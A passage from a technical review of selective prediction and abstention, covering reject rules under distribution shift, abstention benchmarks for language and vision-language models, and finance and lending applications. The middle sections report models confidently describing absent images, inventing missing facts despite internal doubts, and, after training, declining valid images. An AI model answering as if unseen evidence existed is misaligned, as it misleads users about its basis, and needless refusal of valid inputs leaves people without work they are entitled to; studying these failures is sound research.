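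Kuboyama made 108 such comparisons on nine datasets. Labels for the disagreements were always enough to pick the winner by accuracy, but never enough to pick it by AUGRC. Finding the AUGRC winner took 56% to 57% of the labels on average, even when the most useful ones were chosen with hindsight. In a test with pretrained image classifiers, choosing the best confidence score took 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels. These figures are for finding the exact winner on a given test set. Allowing a difference in AUGRC of 0.0005 lowered the range for the image classifiers to between 50% and 67%, and a rough estimate from a random sample would need even fewer labels. But checking a few hundred labels is unlikely to show which of two nearly equal selectors is better.

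### When informativeness is never observed

Even with correct test labels, which let us check the predictions, we can't tell whether the selector rejected the right inputs, because real data don't mark which inputs were informative.

Labels for rejected inputs can set an upper limit on the noise rate among them, but not a lower limit without further assumptions. If a predictor is wrong on 30% of new cases from the rejected group, the average noise rate there is at most about 30%, because the best possible predictor would make no more errors. If it is wrong on 50%, the inputs may be uninformative, or a better model might have found the pattern. For the same reason, nobody can measure the Bayes-noise term in Rabanser and Papernot's bound from labels alone, or confirm that a problem has the noise gap that Zhang and colleagues assume.

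Repeated labels help where they exist. If 50 people label one photograph and split 30 to 20, the probability that a person picks the more popular label is 0.6, give or take about 0.14. That measures disagreement between people, though, and they might agree if the photograph were sharper. Many outcomes happen only once, such as tomorrow's price change or whether a patient recovers. Similar cases can then stand in for repeats, but whether they are similar in the ways that matter depends on which features somebody chose to record.

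## Corrupted and unfamiliar inputs that training never showed

The methods so far assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training and calibration data. Suppose a classifier looks for cracks in photographs of machine parts, with a selector trained on its mistakes. The training photographs were all sharp, but after a year of use the camera lens gets greasy and new photographs are blurred. The selector loss is a sum over training cases, so it is the same whether the selector would accept or reject blurred photographs. What the trained selector does with them depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. The calibration set doesn't help, because it has no blurred photographs either.

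The deep abstaining classifier did learn to reject smudged images, but its training images had the same smudge. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, measured what happens when training covers some faults and not others. A vision-language model answers written questions about images. They trained one, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to decline when the image is blank or isn't the one the question is about. A wrong image could come from the same field (another chest X-ray, say) or from a different one. The table gives the share of useless images that the model treated as evidence, and the share of valid images on which it declined:

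| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same field | Wrong, other field | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| valid only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| valid and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| valid and wrong, same field | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| valid and wrong, other field | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| all four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

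Training on blank images solved the problem of blank images and did almost nothing for wrong ones. Wrong images from the same field did teach the model to spot those from other fields, so there is some transfer between similar faults. There is also transfer between subjects. When Ahmed and colleagues left one of ten subject areas out of training, the error rate on the missing area averaged 9.0%, close to the 8.5% of a model trained on all ten. (All these rates are probably too high, since the automatic judge was harsher than human annotators.)

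Rabanser and Papernot suggest importance weighting as one response to a shift in the data. It gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new inputs. That may help if a rare part starts to appear more often in the camera's photographs, but it cannot give more weight to blurred photographs if the training data contains none.

### Near the boundary or far from the data

Ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection can give opposite answers for the same input. Take a blood test whose readings follow a bell curve around 3 in healthy people and around 5 in sick people, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the two groups are equally large, the posterior of "sick" at a reading $x$ is

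$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(x-4)}}.$$

An ambiguity test looks at this posterior. A novelty test looks at the density, which measures how common such readings are.

| Reading | Probability of the likelier label | Density | Ambiguity test | Novelty test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.24 | reject | accept |
| 6.5 | 0.993 | 0.065 | accept | accept |
| 12 | 0.9999999 | $5\times10^{-12}$ | accept | reject |

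A reading of 4 is the most common and carries no information about the patient. A reading of 12 almost certainly comes from a broken instrument, yet the formula gives it a higher confidence than almost any real patient. Raising the confidence threshold would therefore reject almost all real patients before it rejected the 12.

Suppose the instrument breaks and shows 6.5 for everybody. Each reading passes both tests, and no test of a single reading could detect the fault. It becomes obvious only when someone compares several readings.

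### Gates in front of the classifier

The simplest defence is an input-quality check, which measures a property of the input and compares it with a fixed limit. For blur, a program can measure how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, with the limit set so that only 1% of good photographs fail. Such a check needs no labels, could catch the greasy lens on the first day, and shows the operator what to fix. But somebody has to think of each fault in advance, so a blur check would still pass a sharp photograph of the wrong part.

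Quality is also only a rough guide to informativeness. A blurred photograph can clearly show that a part has snapped in two, while a perfect one may not show a hairline crack. When Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images, the rate at which a model trained on all four kinds of example declined to answer rose from 22.2% to 74.8%. They count these as false abstentions, but declining is surely right at some level of blur, and finding that level requires labelled examples of blurred images.

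Distance and density scores don't require a list of faults. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe several ways to build such scores. A program can estimate the density of the training inputs, measure a new input's distance to the nearest typical example, or learn a border around the training data. It can also use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, and that in theory should reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly. All of these methods can work from unlabelled inputs.

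Density can be badly misleading when an input has many parts. Suppose each input consists of 1,000 independent, normally distributed measurements, scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where all 1,000 are exactly 0. The squares of a typical input's measurements add up to about 1,000, so its density is lower than that peak by a factor of about $e^{500}$. If the equipment fails and reports 0 for every measurement, the resulting input has a higher density than any real one, and a gate that rejects low densities accepts it. Rejecting unusually high densities as well would fix this case.

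Distances have a different weakness because they depend on what the program compares. Distances between raw pixels, for example, may mostly reflect the background. In a dataset of human actions, Sarkar and colleagues found that similarity scores between images and their correct labels varied much more for some actions than for others, so a single threshold is unlikely to suit every class. Any novelty gate will also reject some inputs that are rare but clear.

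A conformal test turns a novelty score into a p-value. Unlike the conformal prediction sets described earlier, it uses no labels. Hold back $n$ ordinary inputs that played no part in building the score, let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be their scores, and let $s$ be the score of the new input, with higher scores meaning stranger inputs. Then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

If 2 of 99 held-back inputs are at least as strange as the new one, $p$ is 0.03. When the new input comes from the same source as the held-back ones, $p$ has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or less. A gate that rejects inputs when $p$ is 0.05 or less therefore rejects at most 5% of ordinary inputs on average, however poor the score is.

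The test isn't guaranteed to catch faults. If the score doesn't respond to blur, blurred photographs get the same p-values as sharp ones. A small held-back set also limits the test, since with 99 inputs the p-value can't fall below 0.01. But a series of p-values can reveal more than any single one, because ordinary inputs give values spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas the instrument stuck at 6.5 gives the same value every time.

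Ahmed and colleagues tested a similar gate, with a threshold chosen to keep 95% of valid images. It rejected between 3.8% and 7.1% of new valid images, depending on the model, which is close to the intended 5%. Its success with useless images varied far more, and the models still treated between 14.8% and 44.5% of them as evidence.

### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proved that some protection is possible even if an adversary chooses the test inputs. The learner gets $n$ labelled training inputs from a distribution $P$ and $n$ *unlabelled* test inputs from any other distribution $Q$. The correct labels follow some rule $f$ from a class that the learner knows.

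One of their examples shows why the unlabelled test inputs matter. Suppose the inputs are numbers, those labelled positive form a single interval, and all the training inputs are labelled negative. The positive interval must then lie in a gap between neighbouring training inputs (or beyond the outermost ones), but the learner can't tell which gap. Without test inputs, it can be safe only by rejecting every gap, which is nearly everything. If it has the test inputs, it can reject just the gaps that contain more than $k$ of them and answer "negative" elsewhere. It then makes at most $k$ mistakes, because the interval lies in only one gap.

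Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other classes of rules:

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled data.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with $h$ on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, counting only disagreements on inputs not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such rule is left.

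The true rule $f$ is a candidate in step 2 because it agrees with $h$ on the training data. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, $f$ would qualify and the search would continue. Each round removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so the search takes fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. Rejectron never rejects a training input, so it rejects few new inputs from the same source.

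With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of test inputs that the classifier accepts and gets wrong is at most $2\varepsilon^*$, and the share of ordinary inputs from $P$ that it rejects is at most $\varepsilon^*$, where

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals, $d$ is 2. With 100,000 training inputs, 100,000 test inputs and $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon^*$ is about 0.045. Up to logarithmic factors, halving $\varepsilon^*$ takes four times as many training and test inputs, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can't be avoided in general.

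The theorem doesn't limit how many *test* inputs the classifier rejects, and it couldn't, because they may all be unfamiliar. The error is also a share of all test inputs, like Chow's error rate, and in the example it can be as high as 9%. If the classifier rejects 90% of the test inputs, nearly all of the predictions it makes could be wrong.

The theorem also requires $f$ to stay the same, which is a more serious restriction for corrupted inputs. A photograph of an unfamiliar part still has a correct label, so the theorem covers it. The broken blood test violates this requirement, because a reading of 6.5 used to mean that the patient was probably sick and now means nothing. Smudges that turn a four into a perfect nine also violate it. Rejectron has no basis for rejecting either input, since both look just like training inputs with a known label.

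Random outcomes weaken the guarantee too. If the best rule has an error rate of $\eta$ on both the training and the test distribution, no method can in general guarantee that the test error and the rejection rate on ordinary inputs will both be below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. In the earlier problem where 80% of labels are coin tosses, the best error rate is 0.41 and this limit is 0.23. Goldwasser and colleagues have a better result for noise rates that stay below one half everywhere, but it needs many more examples, and their number grows without limit as the noise rate approaches one half. So the theory is mainly about novelty, and a problem with many uninformative inputs still needs an ambiguity test.

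Two further tests used handwritten letters. The training data had only lower-case letters, but half the letters in the first test were capitals. SelectiveNet, which was trained without any unlabelled test inputs, made errors on only 0.81% of the letters it accepted. A selector can therefore handle unfamiliar inputs, though no one could have guaranteed this beforehand.

In the second test, the researchers found one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 almost identical copies of it. SelectiveNet's error rate was 76.8%, which probably covers only the copies, because it is too high to include the ordinary letters that made up half of the set. A method that judges inputs one at a time can't detect that the same odd letter keeps recurring. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a second model to tell training images from test images and rejected those that clearly belonged to the test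 set. With a suitable threshold, this simplified version of their approach had few errors and few false rejections in both tests.

This method needs a batch of test inputs before the decision. When answers can't wait, one could run it every evening on the day's inputs, which would at least reveal the greasy lens the same day.

### Faster algorithms, and inputs that arrive one at a time

Rejectron has to find the rule with the fewest errors on a dataset, which can take impractically long even for simple classes of rules. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaced this step with an easier one, a learner that only has to tolerate noise in one direction. It also proved that the problem Rejectron solves is equivalent to building such a learner, so no easier step would be enough. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024)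 gave the first complete algorithms that stay efficient as the number of features grows. They cover halfspaces, rules that separate two classes with a straight boundary, but they need training data with a convenient distribution such as a bell curve.

A factory might reject a whole day's photographs and clean the lens, instead of deciding about each photograph. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two tasks are computationally equivalent when nothing is assumed about the training distribution, although rejecting the whole batch looks much easier. If a method can reject a batch, it can tell training inputs from test inputs at least slightly better than chance. The proof strengthens this weak signal by splitting the inputs into regions, and the resulting method rejects the regions where test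 inputs far outnumber training inputs. Even batch rejection is therefore probably intractable for halfspaces in general. The difficulty disappears if, before seeing the test set, the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

A harder version has no clean training set at all. Inputs arrive one by one, an adversary slips in some of its own, and the learner never finds out which ones. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) describes this as the online form of the 2020 problem. Mistakes count on every input, but rejections count only on ordinary ones. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, settled much of this question in November 2026. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, then over $T$ inputs and for any $\beta>0$ it can achieve

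$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)},\qquad \text{expected false rejections}\le\frac{2T}{\beta}.$$

With a million inputs, $d=1$ and $\beta=T$, that is at most 48 mistakes and an average of two false rejections.

If the learner doesn't know the distribution, and the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, the best possible balance is on the order of $\sqrt{dT}$ mistakes and as many false rejections, or roughly a thousand of each in the same example. Knowing what ordinary inputs look like evidently helps a lot, which is a reason to collect unlabelled data while the equipment still works. These results again require every input to have one correct label, so they don't apply to coin tosses or the broken blood test.

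### General models with missing or damaged images

A general vision-language model has no separate selector, so whether it declines to answer depends on its training. Ahmed and colleagues point out that ordinary training never includes questions with missing images, which leaves the model's behaviour on them undetermined, like the crack detector's behaviour on blurred photographs. In their table, more training on valid images made the model's behaviour on missing images worse.

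In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants described details of the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions like those often used in benchmarks raised this rate to 90–100% for most models. These models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for their successors.

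Accuracy can hide this failure. Across six benchmarks, four of the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average. A selector trained on such answers would learn to accept them, because correct guesses count as successes.

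In other tests, refusal rates varied widely between models, and even within one model across question types. *JMed48k* (2026) removed the figures from Japanese medical licensing questions. Models of the GPT-5 family sometimes declined to answer and explained that the figure was missing, but the other models almost never did. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) asked 1,300 questions about scenes without showing the images. Three open models, including Qwen3-VL-32B, refused none. Gemma 4 31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 counting questions.

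Partly damaged images are a more realistic test. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) blacked out increasing amounts of each image for 300 yes-or-no questions. The accuracy of LLaVA, an open model, fell from 94% to 88% and then 78%, and it never answered "unknown". Most of the new errors were false "no" answers, which rose from 8% to 39% of the questions whose correct answer was yes. With no image, LLaVA answered "no" to every question.

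Training can change this, but it can also make models decline on valid images. Ahmed and colleagues applied their full method to ten models, some of them several times with different random seeds. The share of useless images treated as evidence fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Wrong images from the same field remained the hardest. The share of valid images on which models declined was unpredictable, ranging from 3.5% to 25.0% across four training runs of the same model.

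In a smaller comparison, the trained model and a separate gate that compared image and question each let through 6.0% of unsupported answers. The trained model answered 45.4% of valid questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for the gated model and 55.2% for the original model without a gate.

Counting refusals can also overstate how well a model rejects uninformative inputs. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) found that further training made three open models refuse much more often, but some of the responses contained both a refusal and an attempted answer.

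### Questions that lack a needed fact

Text questions can be uninformative inputs too. "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" can't be answered without the dog's weight. The example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lack a needed fact, while others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The researchers created unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems. Another language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched those of human annotators 88% of the time.

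Models' abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics, where their accuracy had improved. When a question lacked a necessary fact, they often invented it. Allowing longer reasoning generally raised accuracy further but left abstention the same or lower.

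The models' reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to abstain. The failure therefore seems to come partly from training, which should be easier to fix than a real inability to recognize unanswerable inputs.

A system prompt that described when not to answer raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in unnecessary refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem. They also followed Tülu 3, an open model family, through its stages of training. The early stages improved abstention on most kinds of question but sharply reduced it on questions that lacked a needed fact, possibly because the training data contained few such questions. The models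 they tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

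## Finance: predictable moments in mostly random prices

If many traders expect a share to rise tomorrow, they buy it today, which raises the price until little of the expected gain is left. The rest of tomorrow's movement depends mostly on news that nobody has yet. Short-term price changes are therefore close to random most of the time, and a better model can improve predictions only to a limited extent. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the bank Morgan Stanley, give finance as their first example of a problem with many uninformative inputs.

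Exchanges record prices accurately, so there are hardly any wrong labels to correct. The noise is in the outcome itself, and it is just as strong when a trader uses the model as it was in the training data. But a trader can sit out a day and give up only the profit that a trade would have made, which makes rejection more practical here than in problems where somebody needs an answer.

### A price spread with a pull towards its mean

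Zhang and colleagues' example is the *spread* between two assets, such as the difference in price between the shares of two similar oil companies. When the spread is unusually wide, a trader can sell the expensive share, buy the cheap one and wait for the prices to converge. A common model for this is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull towards its mean:

$$dX_t=-\kappa X_t\,dt+\sigma\,dW_t.$$

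Here $X_t$ is the spread's distance from its mean, $\kappa$ is the strength of the pull and $\sigma$ is the size of the random shocks $dW_t$. The pull is zero at the mean and grows with the distance.

Let $x$ be the present distance in long-run standard deviations, and let $\rho$ be the share of a deviation that is left, on average, at the end of the forecast horizon. The spread then ends at $\rho x+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. If it is above its mean now, the chance that it ends below its present level is

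$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\rho)\,x}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(x\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If half of a deviation decays over the horizon, $\rho$ is one half and the chance is $\Phi(0.577x)$.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Chance of ending lower | Average fall, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.25 |
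| 1 | 72% | 0.50 |
| 1.17 | 75% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.00 |

The same figures apply to a rise when the spread is below its mean. The best predictor always predicts that the spread will move back towards the mean, and it is right two thirds of the time. With a rejection penalty of 0.25, Chow's rule accepts only spreads more than 1.17 standard deviations from the mean. These make up 24% of cases, and the predictor is right in 82% of them, compared with 62% of the rest.

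Real strategies have a similar form. In *Statistical Arbitrage in the U.S. Equities Market* (2008), which Zhang and colleagues cite for this model, Avellaneda and Lee opened a trade when a share was 1.25 standard deviations from its estimated equilibrium and closed it at 0.5. Their 1.25 threshold is probably close to 1.17 by coincidence, since the strength of the pull differs between shares.

### Good and bad moments without a gap

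The noise rate in this example falls smoothly from 50% at the mean towards zero far from it. Zhang and colleagues' selector separates inputs at a noise rate of one quarter, which is again 1.17 standard deviations from the mean. The theorem on recovering the selector doesn't apply, because it needs a gap in noise rates around that threshold and there is none. Even a gap of 0.1 would require that no spread have a noise rate between 0.20 and 0.30, but 22% of them do.

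A misplaced threshold still raises the average loss only slightly. If the selector accepts everything beyond 1.0 instead of 1.17, it wrongly accepts 7.5% of all moments, but Chow's average loss rises from about 0.232 to 0.233.

The lack of a gap between two groups of inputs matters more for the choice of threshold, because the trader now has to set the rejection cost precisely. Raising that cost from 0.2 to 0.3 raises coverage from 14% to 36%. Someone has to decide what a missed trade is worth, because the price data can't determine it.

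### Predicting whether the index will rise tomorrow

*Selective Prediction of Financial Trends with Hidden Markov Models* (El-Yaniv and Pidan, 2011) tested rejection on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A hidden Markov model represents the market as always being in one of a few unobserved states, such as a strong upward trend or a sideways market. Each state has its own probabilities of a rise, a fall and a switch to another state. The main model in the paper had five states, and its only input was whether the index had risen or fallen on each of the last three days.

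They compared four rejection rules. One is close to Chow's rule. It uses one model for rises and another for falls, and rejects a day when both fit the recent prices about equally well. The other three estimate how often the model is wrong in each hidden state and reject the days that probably belong to the worst states. The simplest version is too coarse, because rejecting one common state can remove a large share of days. When asked for at least 50% coverage, it made predictions on 63% of days. A second version rejects some days in the next-worst state at random, and a third splits the common states into smaller ones.

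The data were 3,000 daily returns from January 1999 to December 2010. El-Yaniv and Pidan trained on 2,000 days, tested on the next 50, then moved both windows forward by 50 days and repeated this until the data ran out. All four rules had lower error rates at lower coverage, and splitting the states worked best.

The improvement was small in absolute terms. The plotted error rates run from about 50% down to somewhere above 40%, and the lower ones are the least certain. At the strictest setting, the best rule made predictions on only 13% of the 1,000 test days. With about 130 predictions, the standard error is more than four percentage points, nearly half the height of the plot.

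El-Yaniv and Pidan also tested whether the estimates behind the rules carried over from the training period to the test period. The market was in each state about as often in both periods, but a state's error rate in training was a poor guide to its error rate afterwards. They call this the main obstacle to better results. Any selector that learns from past mistakes has the same weakness, because in a market this noisy, a state can have a high error rate in training just by chance.

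### Deciding when to trust a stock ranker

Sanderink (2026), in *When Alpha Breaks*, adds rejection to a model that ranks up to 100 AI-related American shares. The model uses past returns, volatility and trading volume to rank the shares by expected performance over the next 20 trading days. A simple test portfolio buys the top ten and bets against the bottom ten. The data run from February 2016 to February 2025.

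The first level of rejection decides whether to use the ranker at all on a given date. The decision depends on a score, which is mostly a running average of how well the ranker's recent orderings matched the returns that followed, with smaller adjustments for unusual inputs and for disagreement with a second model. If the score is below 0.2, the portfolio stays in cash.

A day counts as good if the ranking correlates positively with later returns. Of all days, 66% were good, compared with 80% of the days the gate accepted. The gate rejected 47% of all days, and about half of those (527 of 1,047) were good. A gate based on the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, did slightly worse than chance. In the first half of 2023, for example, the VIX was high by recent standards but the ranker worked well.

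The 80% may also be too high. Sanderink defines a day's label as the latest correlation whose 20-day returns are complete, and the gate's average includes that value too. If the calculation follows this definition, the gate partly describes the past month instead of predicting the next trade.

At the second level, a separate model predicts how far each share will end up from its place in the ranking, and the portfolio cuts the weight of the most uncertain 15% by 30%. Sanderink first considered following the usual advice to give shares less weight the more uncertain they are. But the shares at the top and bottom of a ranking have the furthest to move, so they tend to have the largest predicted errors, and they are also the shares that the portfolio trades. The median correlation between uncertainty and the strength of the ranker's signal was 0.62. Rejecting shares by uncertainty would therefore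 remove many of the best opportunities.

The results depend heavily on how one measures them. The *Sharpe ratio* is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of the returns. Sanderink's comparison of policies gives these yearly values:

| Policy | Whole period | 2016–2023 | From 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trade | 2.73 | 3.11 | 1.65 |
| Gate only | 1.93 | 2.04 | −0.32 |
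| Gate, with smaller positions in volatile shares | 1.89 | 1.97 | 0.38 |
| The same, with the cap on uncertain shares | 1.88 | 1.93 | 0.93 |

The ungated portfolio has the highest Sharpe ratio in every period, including the one from 2024 on, when the ranker was at its weakest. The exact values are doubtful, because the paper's text gives very different figures for some of these policies, such as 0.88 instead of 1.88 for the last one. Sanderink argues that gated and ungated results aren't directly comparable, because a gated portfolio earns nothing while it is in cash. But for a trader whose money has no other use, those missed returns are a real loss and belong in the comparison. A portfolio that trades 53% of the time needs a Sharpe ratio at least $1/\sqrt{0.53}\approx1.37$ times as high while it trades to match one that always trades.

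The gate could still be worth having in a larger system that Sanderink imagines, where the idle money would go to other models, but Sanderink doesn't test such a system.

### Forecasting studies outside the markets

Two other papers from 2026 develop rejection for forecasts of whole sequences. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time series Forecasting* (Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues, 2026) mentions finance as a motivation, but none of its 24 datasets is financial. They include brain signals, daily temperatures, COVID-19 cases and leaf outlines.

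Their methods can reject part of a forecast. Suppose the expected squared errors for the next four days are 1, 2, 4 and 7, and each forecast day is worth 3. The best forecast that starts tomorrow covers two days, because the third would add more error than it is worth. Letting forecasts stop early lowered the average error by 7% compared with accepting or rejecting them whole. Letting them start later as well lowered it by another 2%. Even their method for whole forecasts had 14% to 19% less error than three existing methods.

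Expecting the same in a market would be risky. Stradiotti and colleagues assume the series are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, and split them at random into training, calibration and test sets. But shares tend to rise and fall together, and a trader has to train on the past and trade in the future.

*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of changed conditions. It uses monthly and quarterly series from forecasting research, including tourism figures, and doesn't test trading. A second model uses features of the recent values, such as trend and seasonality, to predict whether the next forecast will be unusually bad for that series, so it can reject a forecast before it is computed.

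They trained this second model on one collection and then moved it to another, with some adjustment on earlier data from the new collection. These are the average percentage errors, as fractions, for one forecasting model on the monthly tourism series:

| Rejection score | None rejected | 10% rejected | 20% rejected | 40% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from features | 0.288 | 0.267 | 0.249 | 0.215 |
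| Variability of recent errors | 0.288 | 0.268 | 0.255 | 0.228 |
| Width of the prediction interval | 0.288 | 0.291 | 0.304 | 0.325 |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 0.288 | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.172 |

Rejecting the forecasts with the widest intervals increased the average error. A trader might well use interval width as a rejection score, since a wide interval is the obvious sign of an uncertain forecast. The learned score did much better, but the variability of recent errors worked almost as well on these series.

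### Accuracy and profit

A selector that raises accuracy can still lower profit. In the spread example, a trader who bets on a return to the mean gains $x/2$ on average before costs. If opening and closing the trade costs $k$, in the same units, the average trade is profitable only when $x$ exceeds $2k$. That threshold has no fixed relation to an accuracy of 75%:

| Cost of a trade | Break-even distance | Accuracy there | Profit per period, trading beyond break-even | Profit per period with the 75% rule |
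|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 61% | 0.198 | 0.141 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 81% | 0.029 | 0.020 |

When trading is cheap, the 75% rule rejects many trades that are right only 61% to 75% of the time but still make money. When trading is expensive, it accepts spreads between 1.17 and 1.5, which usually move the right way but not far enough to cover the cost. In both cases, the trader loses about 30% of the possible profit. The two thresholds agree only if a trade costs about 0.58 standard deviations.

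Sanderink's results show a similar mismatch in real prices. From 2024 on, the correlation between the ranking and later returns averaged 0.01, yet the portfolio that always traded did well. The correlation covers every share, while the portfolio holds only the top and bottom ten. One version of the portfolio gained 64% in a single month of that period, and missing such a month would cost more than many correct rejections could save.

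El-Yaniv and Pidan measured only how often their predictions were right, not profits or trading costs. Zhang and colleagues' volatility test is even further from measuring trading results, since someone who knows that volatility will rise still doesn't know whether to buy or sell a share.

### When the market changes after training

Suppose one of the two oil companies makes a large discovery, and the mean of the spread rises by three standard deviations. A spread of 2 is now below its mean, so the chance that it falls is 28%. A model trained on the old prices still gives 88%. The model becomes more confident as the spread moves further from its old mean, so a stricter confidence threshold would keep the worst trades and reject the harmless ones.

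*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states that accuracy rises steadily with the confidence threshold only if predictions for cases between any two thresholds are, on average, no more accurate than those for cases above the higher one. Doku tested this on film ratings, shopping and hospital data, but not on finance. When the film data were split by time, a confidence score based on the number of past ratings broke the condition as often as random rejection did. Scores based on recent behaviour or disagreement between models broke it less often, but still did so.

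Monitoring the model's own results, as Sanderink's gate does, can detect a change like this, but only after a delay, because each 20-day forecast takes 20 trading days to check. In March 2024 the ranking's correlation with later returns was −0.11, but the gate's health score was still normal, so the gate didn't prevent that month's losses. By May the gate had stopped all trading. If the bad period had lasted only a month, the gate would have let the portfolio take the losses and then made it miss the recovery.

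Predictable moments may also become less profitable as more traders look for them. After costs, the better of Avellaneda and Lee's two types of strategy averaged a Sharpe ratio of 1.44 from 1997 to 2007, but only 0.9 from 2003 on. In *Performance of Pairs Trading Strategies Based on Principal Component Analysis Methods*, Sun found ratios of about 0.90 to 0.95 with a similar method on Chinese shares from 2005 to 2024, so the opportunities haven't vanished everywhere. Both results come from simulated trading on past prices.

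### Thresholds chosen on past prices

A trader who tries many thresholds on the same history will find some that worked by luck. If the trader tests 20 independent rules with no predictive value on 100 past trades each, the best rule will typically be right about 59% of the time, but its accuracy on new trades will be 50%. Stricter thresholds make this worse because they leave fewer trades for judging each rule.

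The usual protection is to fix every setting before looking at a final stretch of data. Sanderink reports doing this, with all choices made on the years up to 2023. But the final period has only 14 monthly returns, so the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 0.9. Luck could easily produce the rise from 0.38 to 0.93 that seemed to come from the cap on uncertain shares, even after allowing for both policies trading in the same months.

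The guarantees from a calibration set don't solve this either, because they require many independent cases and a stable market. Sanderink's 2,218 daily results use overlapping 20-day returns, so they cover only about 111 separate periods.

### Loans

Lending is different because an applicant still needs an answer when the model rejects their case. The lender can pass the case to a loan officer, ask for more documents or refuse the loan. The first two take time and money, which the rejection cost should include. Refusing the loan treats the rejection as a prediction that the applicant won't repay, even though the model was meant to give no prediction. This would probably hurt people with short credit histories most, since the model has the least information about them.

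For an investor choosing among loans on a platform such as Lending Club, passing over a loan is like not trading. But the loans whose repayment is easiest to predict are not necessarily the best investments. Suppose a safe loan pays 5% interest and has a 2% chance of default, a riskier one pays 15% and has a 10% chance, and the investor loses 60% of the money in a default. The safe loan earns 3.7% on average and the riskier one 7.5%, but a selector that accepts only near-certain repayments would choose the safe loan.

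Refusing applicants also limits what a lender can learn later. Lending Club's records, on which Zhang and colleagues tested their method, show repayments only for funded loans. If a lender refuses every applicant the selector rejects, it never finds out which of them would have repaid, so it has no labels for those cases when it trains the next selector.

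## Healthcare: missing tests, poor images and patients left without an answer

A trader can choose not to trade on an unpredictable day, but a patient whose case the model rejects still needs care. Someone has to order another test, take another photograph or decide without the model's help. The benefit of rejecting a case therefore depends on what happens next, and the right next step depends on why the input was uninformative.

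### A gene panel without the relevant gene

Tumours grow because of *driver mutations*, genetic changes that make cells multiply. Most driver mutations are rare, and laboratories with limited budgets routinely test for only a few of the most common ones, so a standard panel misses most of those that could matter for a given patient. If an untested gene drives the tumour, the panel's results may seem unrelated to how the patient fares. Zhang and colleagues give this as their medical example of uninformative data, and argue that automatically identifying such patients would justify testing more of their genes.

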